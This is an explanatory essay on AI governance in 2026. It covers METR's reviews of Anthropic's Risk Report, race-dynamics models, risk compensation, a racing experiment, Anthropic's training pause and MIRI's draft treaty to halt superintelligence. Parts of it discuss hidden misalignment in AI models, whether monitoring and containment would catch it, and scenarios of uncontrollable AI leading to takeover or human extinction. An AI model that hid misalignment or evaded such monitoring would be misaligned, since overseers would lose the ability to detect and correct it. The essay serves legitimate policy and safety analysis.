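A review from October 2026 suggests what the accord's third layer could achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued in August that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It relied on several claims, including that the models probably could not do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and containment would probably stop most kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

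Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

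The reviewers thus accepted the company's conclusion but doubted much of its reasoning. This matters because reassurance based on a model's limits disappears as models improve. How long a good audit result remains valid depends on how fast the company develops its next model, which the accord does not limit.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check evidence the company had left out of it. Examples in it that were missing from the public version still led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

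METR had much more access for a second review in November, which concerned the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different dangers, so they do not show how much the extra access mattered. Both concern one company's models in one month, and even an equally thorough review of every company that signed the accord would reveal nothing about developers that did not sign it.

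### Gan's model of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than under a common speed limit. The model covers three companies during a *takeoff*, a period in which AI speeds up AI research. The takeoff begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

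Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research to make its models stronger, and safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. Every month with a powerful model in use adds some risk of losing control, and so does every step to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. Companies that go slowly therefore spend more months exposed to each model but know more before they build the next one.

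A catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a large commercial prize. Finishing a year before a rival improves a company's odds of beating that rival by a factor of about 2.5.

The model adds up the danger over the whole takeoff into a total hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A company that could delay by a month compares the resulting fall in *H* with what it would lose by finishing later. It accepts the delay only if *H* falls by at least:

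*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, which Gan sets at 0.25%. *κ* is the strength of the advantage from finishing early, 0.075, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, one half. The first term is 0.75%, three times the cost of waiting, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The second term, 7.5%, comes from the prize. The two terms add up to about 8.3%, so a racing company refuses any month of delay that lowers *H* by less than 0.083. If the three companies decided together, they would accept a month that lowered *H* by only 0.0025, because one of them will win the prize at any speed.

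| Situation | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
| A common rule that may delay takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The best common rule for the companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

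Raising every company's safety share fivefold, to 25%, helps, but the companies respond by moving computing power from customers to capability research, and takeoff becomes shorter. (The takeoff length in that row follows from Gan's formula for the arrival date.) With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because its audits can improve safety work but do not reduce what each company gains from speed.

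The best common rule is close to a halt. Companies would do almost no capability research for nearly six years, while their computing power grew almost 3,000-fold. Investors seem unlikely to keep paying for chips at that rate for companies whose products barely improved. The rule that allows a one-year delay is more realistic, and it still reduces the risk more than the safety requirement does.

The model also connects the race to nonproliferation, because companies in it race harder when there are more of them. With two companies, each uses 11% of its computing for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four or five, each uses as much as it can, and the chance rises to 81%. Keeping the number of developers small would thus make them more careful, as Barnett and Scher also argue. This effect depends on how Gan counts danger. If each additional company adds its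 own fixed amount of danger, companies may not race harder as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

### Why publishing everything would slow the race

The most surprising result is that, in the model, open source slows companies to the pace of the best common rule without anyone forcing them to. If every company published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve a company's odds of winning the prize. Each company's research would also move all three forward together, bringing everyone's arrival closer and raising everyone's danger in the same proportion. A company deciding how much research to do would therefore weigh earlier arrival against greater danger just as the whole industry would.

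Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. A company that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. Research that it never publishes gives it a private reason to go faster. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also read the findings. Open-weight releases fall even further short, because developers usually publish the finished models but keep much of the underlying research private.

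Gan also considers only the danger of losing control. Immediate publication would slow this race more than any other policy, but it would be the worst one for preventing misuse because it would give terrorists every new capability as soon as it existed.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan took the model's 18-month race and 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both figures are judgements about a possible future. He then set the value of finishing early so that the companies would devote half their computing to capability research. Because he assumed this level of racing, the model can be used to work out what else would be true if companies raced this hard, but not to predict whether they will.

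If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the best common rule still reduces it to 3.8%. That is a difference of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The prize explains about 44% of the difference, down from 65%, when Gan averages two ways of calculating its share. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule extends it to 84 months and reduces the risk to 4%. The main calculation no longer works for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months or a full-speed risk below about 12%, because no value of finishing early makes the companies settle on half their computing.

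The model's most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. In the model, a year of ordinary safety research reduces later danger by almost two-thirds. If safety research taught people nothing, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the takeoff. The model's case for a speed limit therefore depends on researchers making good use of the extra time. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff ends, and that companies ignore the revenue they earn during it.

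### When safer technology leads to more risk

In the model, companies that must do more safety work race faster. This is *risk compensation*, or taking more risks because an activity has become safer. American officials feared the same effect if they gave Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. Robert Trager and colleagues studied it in a 2022 model of competing AI companies, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains. A company can usually get more performance from its AI by accepting more danger. When researchers discover a better safety technique, the company can keep the same performance and be safer, or trade some of the added safety for a more powerful system. People usually give up only part of the added safety, but companies that fear losing to a rival may give up all of it.

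A small example shows how this can happen. Two companies each choose a performance level *p*. A company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and its AI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*/*K*, where *K* measures how much researchers know about safety. Each company wants to win without causing a catastrophe. When both choose the same *p*, a small increase by one company raises its chance of winning at a relative rate of 1/(2*p*) and lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe at a relative rate of 1/(*K* − *p*). These effects balance when *p* = *K*/3, so the risk from each system is one third, whatever *K* is. If researchers double *K*, both companies double their performance, and their chances of winning and the risk from each system stay the same.

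The result changes if technology limits how far performance can go. In the table, the limit is 12.

| Safety knowledge (*K*) | Risk per system if performance stayed at 10 | Performance the companies choose | Actual risk per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 10 | 33% |
| 36 | 28% | 12 | 33% |
| 60 | 17% | 12 | 20% |
| 120 | 8% | 12 | 10% |

A modest improvement in safety does not reduce the risk, but further improvements do once the companies reach the limit of how powerful a system they can build. Trager and colleagues' model has the same pattern. As Modeling Cooperation points out, safety research may therefore be most useful when companies care little about safety, because they are already at that limit. It is less useful when they hold back out of caution, since a small improvement may persuade them to build more powerful systems. A safety discovery can even raise the total risk,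 but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

These models differ on how much of the safety benefit companies lose by racing faster. In Gan's calculations, faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain from more productive safety research. In Trager and colleagues' model, it can cancel the whole gain. Nobody has measured the effect for real AI companies, though there are signs that it exists. For example, Anthropic released a model similar to Mythos Preview to the public once it had safeguards it trusted.

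Helping the most careful company win may not solve the problem. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the effect of subsidising one developer's computing power. A large enough subsidy makes AI very safe, because the favoured developer no longer fears its rivals and can spend heavily on safety. But a subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its competitors often makes everyone less safe.

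### Do small failures prevent large ones?

Better safety could also be harmful without any competition. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk:

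1. An AI system will eventually have a serious safety failure, for example one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument does not apply to most safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

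They discuss three kinds of reply. *Optimists* deny that a failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. *Mitigators* accept that AI will fail but expect people to limit the damage. *Holists* think it is a mistake to look only at the first failure, because a serious failure might teach people more than a minor one, or AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh the harm.

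Cappelen and colleagues think all these replies have serious problems. Against the optimists, they argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which can never be perfectly reliable. Preventing harm also requires a precision that causing it does not. Using AI to improve safety may not be enough. If the powers to protect and to harm grow together, the power to harm will sometimes be ahead, and even a brief lead could be disastrous.

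The first premise is still too strong. Suppose a safety measure doubles the damage from a failure but reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 40%. The expected damage falls by a fifth. If the measure reduced the chance only to 60%, the expected damage would rise by a fifth. The argument therefore gives a reason to avoid safety measures that merely postpone failure, but it is much weaker against those that make failure unlikely.

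The second premise fails once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, since a later failure could hardly be worse. The philosophers accept that the climber's fall gets no worse above a fatal height, though they suggest that AI could do things worse than killing everyone. The third premise assumes that developers keep building more powerful AI for as long as nothing goes wrong. If capabilities were limited, developers could improve safety without making AI more powerful. The argument is therefore more persuasive against safety work in an unrestricted race than against safety work in general.

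Small failures sometimes lead people to act, as the hacking incidents of 2026 led to the accord. But the accord is only a voluntary promise, and minor disasters would have to produce a stronger response to prevent major ones.

### An experiment on falling behind

Gan and Trager assume that companies calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

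The participant who had gone further won a prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Participants did not choose safe development significantly more often when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. A person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

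The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that participants copied their rivals. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen it. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113), and it applied only after both players had chosen safe development.

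The experiment thus supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one developer to another more than the idea that falling behind causes it. It may also mean that developers copy restraint if they can see it. But a setback in the experiment harmed only the person who took the risks, while an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Companies also have boards, employees and regulators who might stop them from copying a rival.

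### One company's pause

If developers do copy one another, a careful company might slow the race by going first, but in Gan's model this helps only partly. When one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the best common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three. A very small slowdown by one company does not make the others slow down.

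Anthropic tried a modest slowdown in November 2026. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

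In December, the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about a seventeenth of the length of Anthropic's pause. By a rough calculation from Gan's figures, a six-week delay by every developer would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, and a delay of two or three days would lower it by about 0.2 percentage points. The pause may do more for the safety of Anthropic's own next model, if the company does not use the improvement to justify building a more dangerous one.

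## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

A six-week pause by one company achieves little because other developers keep working. An agreement among governments could stop all of them, which would be close to the best common rule in Gan's model. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries that neither build superintelligence nor let anyone in their territory build it.

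The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before a model exists, so most of the rules limit computing power instead. The draft measures chips in units of the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | The developer reports the run, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
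| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal to train. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Many of these have open weights, so nobody could recall them. The draft limits only how much further training they receive.

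The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore avoid reporting a modest training run, but would find it hard to complete a prohibited one.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them to declared sites and register every chip in them. It would then update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training. One method is to slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. This is practical for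 now because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for making them.

### Why the draft restricts research

The obvious objection to a compute threshold is that better algorithms will make it useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. After four years, the limit would be a fifth of an H100, about the power of a home computer. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computing as about two years of typical progress in algorithms.

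The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. A technical body with representatives from each member country would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

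In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would stretch those four years to forty. Progress would probably slow less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. But even a ban that some researchers evaded could keep the compute limits effective for much longer.

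### Looking for hidden research

Research is harder to find than a data centre. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100s. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 unmonitored, so counting chips will not catch experiments that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want a bigger cluster to test them.

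Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban on research. Some would produce evidence for as long as the ban lasted, while others would only slow the research at the start.

| Measure | What it does | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, and ordinary spying | Finds secret projects | As long as the projects need people who might talk or leave traces |
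| Resident auditors and automated code review at known AI organisations | Finds banned work there | Indefinitely, but only at organisations that inspectors know about |
| Review of all training on monitored chips | Finds new methods that someone may have developed in secret | Indefinitely, but only on those chips |
| Monitoring what people ask AI models to do | Stops them from using AI for banned research | Indefinitely, if it covers nearly all the relevant chips |
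| Keeping today's algorithms and training data secret | Denies a secret project a head start | Until the project rediscovers or steals them |
| Keeping the weights of research-capable AI secure | Stops a secret project from automating its work | Until someone steals, publishes or matches the model |

Several of these measures have precedents. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Resident inspectors have worked at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

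Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A project with hidden chips could test ideas and train models without using a monitored cluster. Whistleblowers are the best defence while such a project needs skilled people, but they become less useful as AI takes over the research. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

The draft's inspection rules also have a weakness. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the agreement's Executive Council. But the council acts only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own verification, including through its intelligence agencies, and by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

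### How the option to stop could disappear

Governments are not ready to sign such an agreement, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In their research agenda of May 2025, Barnett and Scher asked for a more modest step, which is to build the technical means, laws and institutions to halt dangerous AI worldwide if governments decide to. They called this an Off Switch. Even people who think a halt is unnecessary today might want to keep this option, but the spread of AI could remove it in several ways.

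One problem is that too many countries could become able to continue AI development, and each would be another government to persuade or restrain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

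The spread of AI that can do AI research is also dangerous, even if that AI could not itself cause a catastrophe, because anyone who had downloaded it could keep improving AI after the leading companies had stopped. Barnett and Scher suggest asking, before a developer releases a model's weights, whether the world could still build an Off Switch afterwards.

A halt could also come after someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. Limits on training would then be too late, and governments would have to monitor every computer able to run a copy. The draft by Scher and colleagues assumes that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is harder to make about newer models, since METR thinks Anthropic's July 2026 models may have crossed the warning threshold for automated AI research. If they have, an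 agreement signed now would need to control how people use the best existing models as well as how they train new ones.

### From "nobody can control it" to "nobody may build it"

Besides the claim that nobody can control superintelligence, the case for this ban also requires that an uncontrolled one would harm everyone, not only its builder, and that some builders would go ahead anyway. Scher and colleagues argue for both of these further claims, and think even a 10% chance of human extinction would be reason enough to stop.

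Two arguments could support the ban. The *no-control argument* is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so even the most careful developer would cause a disaster. The *careless-builder argument* is that some developers could control it but others could not or would not. The conditions for ending the ban depend on which argument is used to justify it.

| | No-control argument | Careless-builder argument |
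|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | Everyone | Everyone who does not use a working method of control |
| What would justify ending the total ban | Strong evidence that a method of control works | The same evidence, and a way to check who is using the method |
| What must continue afterwards | Perhaps nothing, if every builder adopts the method | Chip tracking, inspections and enforcement against careless builders |

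If the only reason for the ban is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, solving the control problem removes that reason. If careless builders are also a danger, governments could then replace the halt with nonproliferation. They could license developers who had shown that their systems were safe, but they would have to keep stopping everyone else. Yudkowsky's pivotal act has the same purpose, except that here governments would act by agreement.

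Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the no-control argument. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, and that fear of misalignment and takeover is the main motive for the halt. But solving alignment would not be enough to meet their suggested conditions for lifting it. These include a years-long record of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work, as well as strong controls on misuse and proliferation and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The extra conditions make sense because an aligned superintelligence could still obey a terrorist or a dictator.

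Governments would also need to recognise a solution. Barnett and Scher say that an agreement banning only misaligned AI is "currently impossible", because existing methods cannot reliably distinguish misaligned from aligned AI. A developer might therefore solve the problem without being able to prove it to a rival government.

The draft's articles include none of these conditions, and the treaty has unlimited duration. The Executive Council can amend it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after researchers had solved alignment, perhaps because it expected the other country to benefit more from superintelligence.

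### Force, surveillance and countries that refuse

The draft would authorise members to stop any project trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that had not joined. They would normally start with measures such as sanctions, and could move on to sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A member taking such action would have to explain it publicly, stop when the threat was over and seize no territory. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

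Scher and colleagues mention the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for using force, but after those strikes inspectors could no longer account for Iran's uranium. Bombing a data centre could leave inspectors unable to account for the surviving chips in the same way. Force is also much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that these two countries could instead each let the other install a switch to shut down their clusters permanently.

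Scher warns that governments could abuse the powers to track researchers and monitor computers, using them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This assumes that somebody can control superintelligence. If nobody can, the company's leaders would not gain that power, and the danger of extinction would be the only reason left to accept more surveillance.

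A ban may also bind careful countries while reckless ones continue. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article from August 2026, argues that "unilateral disarmament does not work". It cites the countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American power more than the treaty with stopping others. That record counts against the draft because Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a large nuclear war. An agreement that worked only as well as the nuclear treaty would therefore not be good enough.

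But the draft does not ask one country to disarm alone, and it too would depend on the power of its leading members. In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that the treaty could work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. This argument is fairly convincing if China joins. Without China, the coalition would have to stop a nuclear power that makes some of its own AI chips.

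Governments could also build up to a ban without anyone stopping first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a path on which the United States and China first track chips at home and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They then tell each other about major training runs and jointly test verification methods before accepting binding limits. The early steps have some support. According to the Free Beacon, thousands of AI company employees signed a letter in summer 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

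### Lost benefits and safety research

If superintelligence could be made safe, a halt lasting decades would deprive people of large benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race but set out the best arguments for one. Aligned AI could speed up economic growth, cure diseases and perhaps counteract ageing, and people who die during a halt would never receive those benefits. The draft reduces the loss by allowing existing models and specialised tools, and the technical body could authorise larger training runs for medicine. But some loss would remain because the ban covers the general abilities from which supporters of rapid progress expect the most benefit.

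Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the argument that slowing AI slows alignment research. Researchers learn from studying more capable models, and such models may eventually do much of the research themselves. Under the draft, researchers could still study existing models, and the technical body could approve exceptions for safety evaluations. Other work would be harder to classify as safety work or restricted research, because a training method that makes an AI follow instructions better may also make it more capable.

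A ban could slow safety research and still allow more of it before superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence were five years away and a ban delayed it to twenty years away, research at half its present speed would make ten years' worth of progress instead of five. This advantage disappears if the crucial problems appear only in models that the ban forbids. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI could safely do this research instead, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may already be too dangerous to trust.

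Success in safety research could then weaken the ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a table of payoffs for two countries. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they can illustrate the effect of better control. Suppose that racing causes a catastrophe, worth 0 to everyone, with probability *c*. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *c*), which is less than the 3 for mutual restraint if *c* is above 25%, but more if better control brings *c* below 25%.

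If *c* is 50%, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since racing alone is worth only 2. The agreement then mainly needs a way to verify that nobody is cheating. If researchers reduce *c* to 10%, racing alone is worth 3.6, and the agreement also needs penalties for cheating. Better control would make the ban less necessary and cheating more attractive, while a 10% chance of catastrophe remained. Governments would therefore have good reason to settle how the ban ends, and what replaces it, while they still believe that nobody could win the race.
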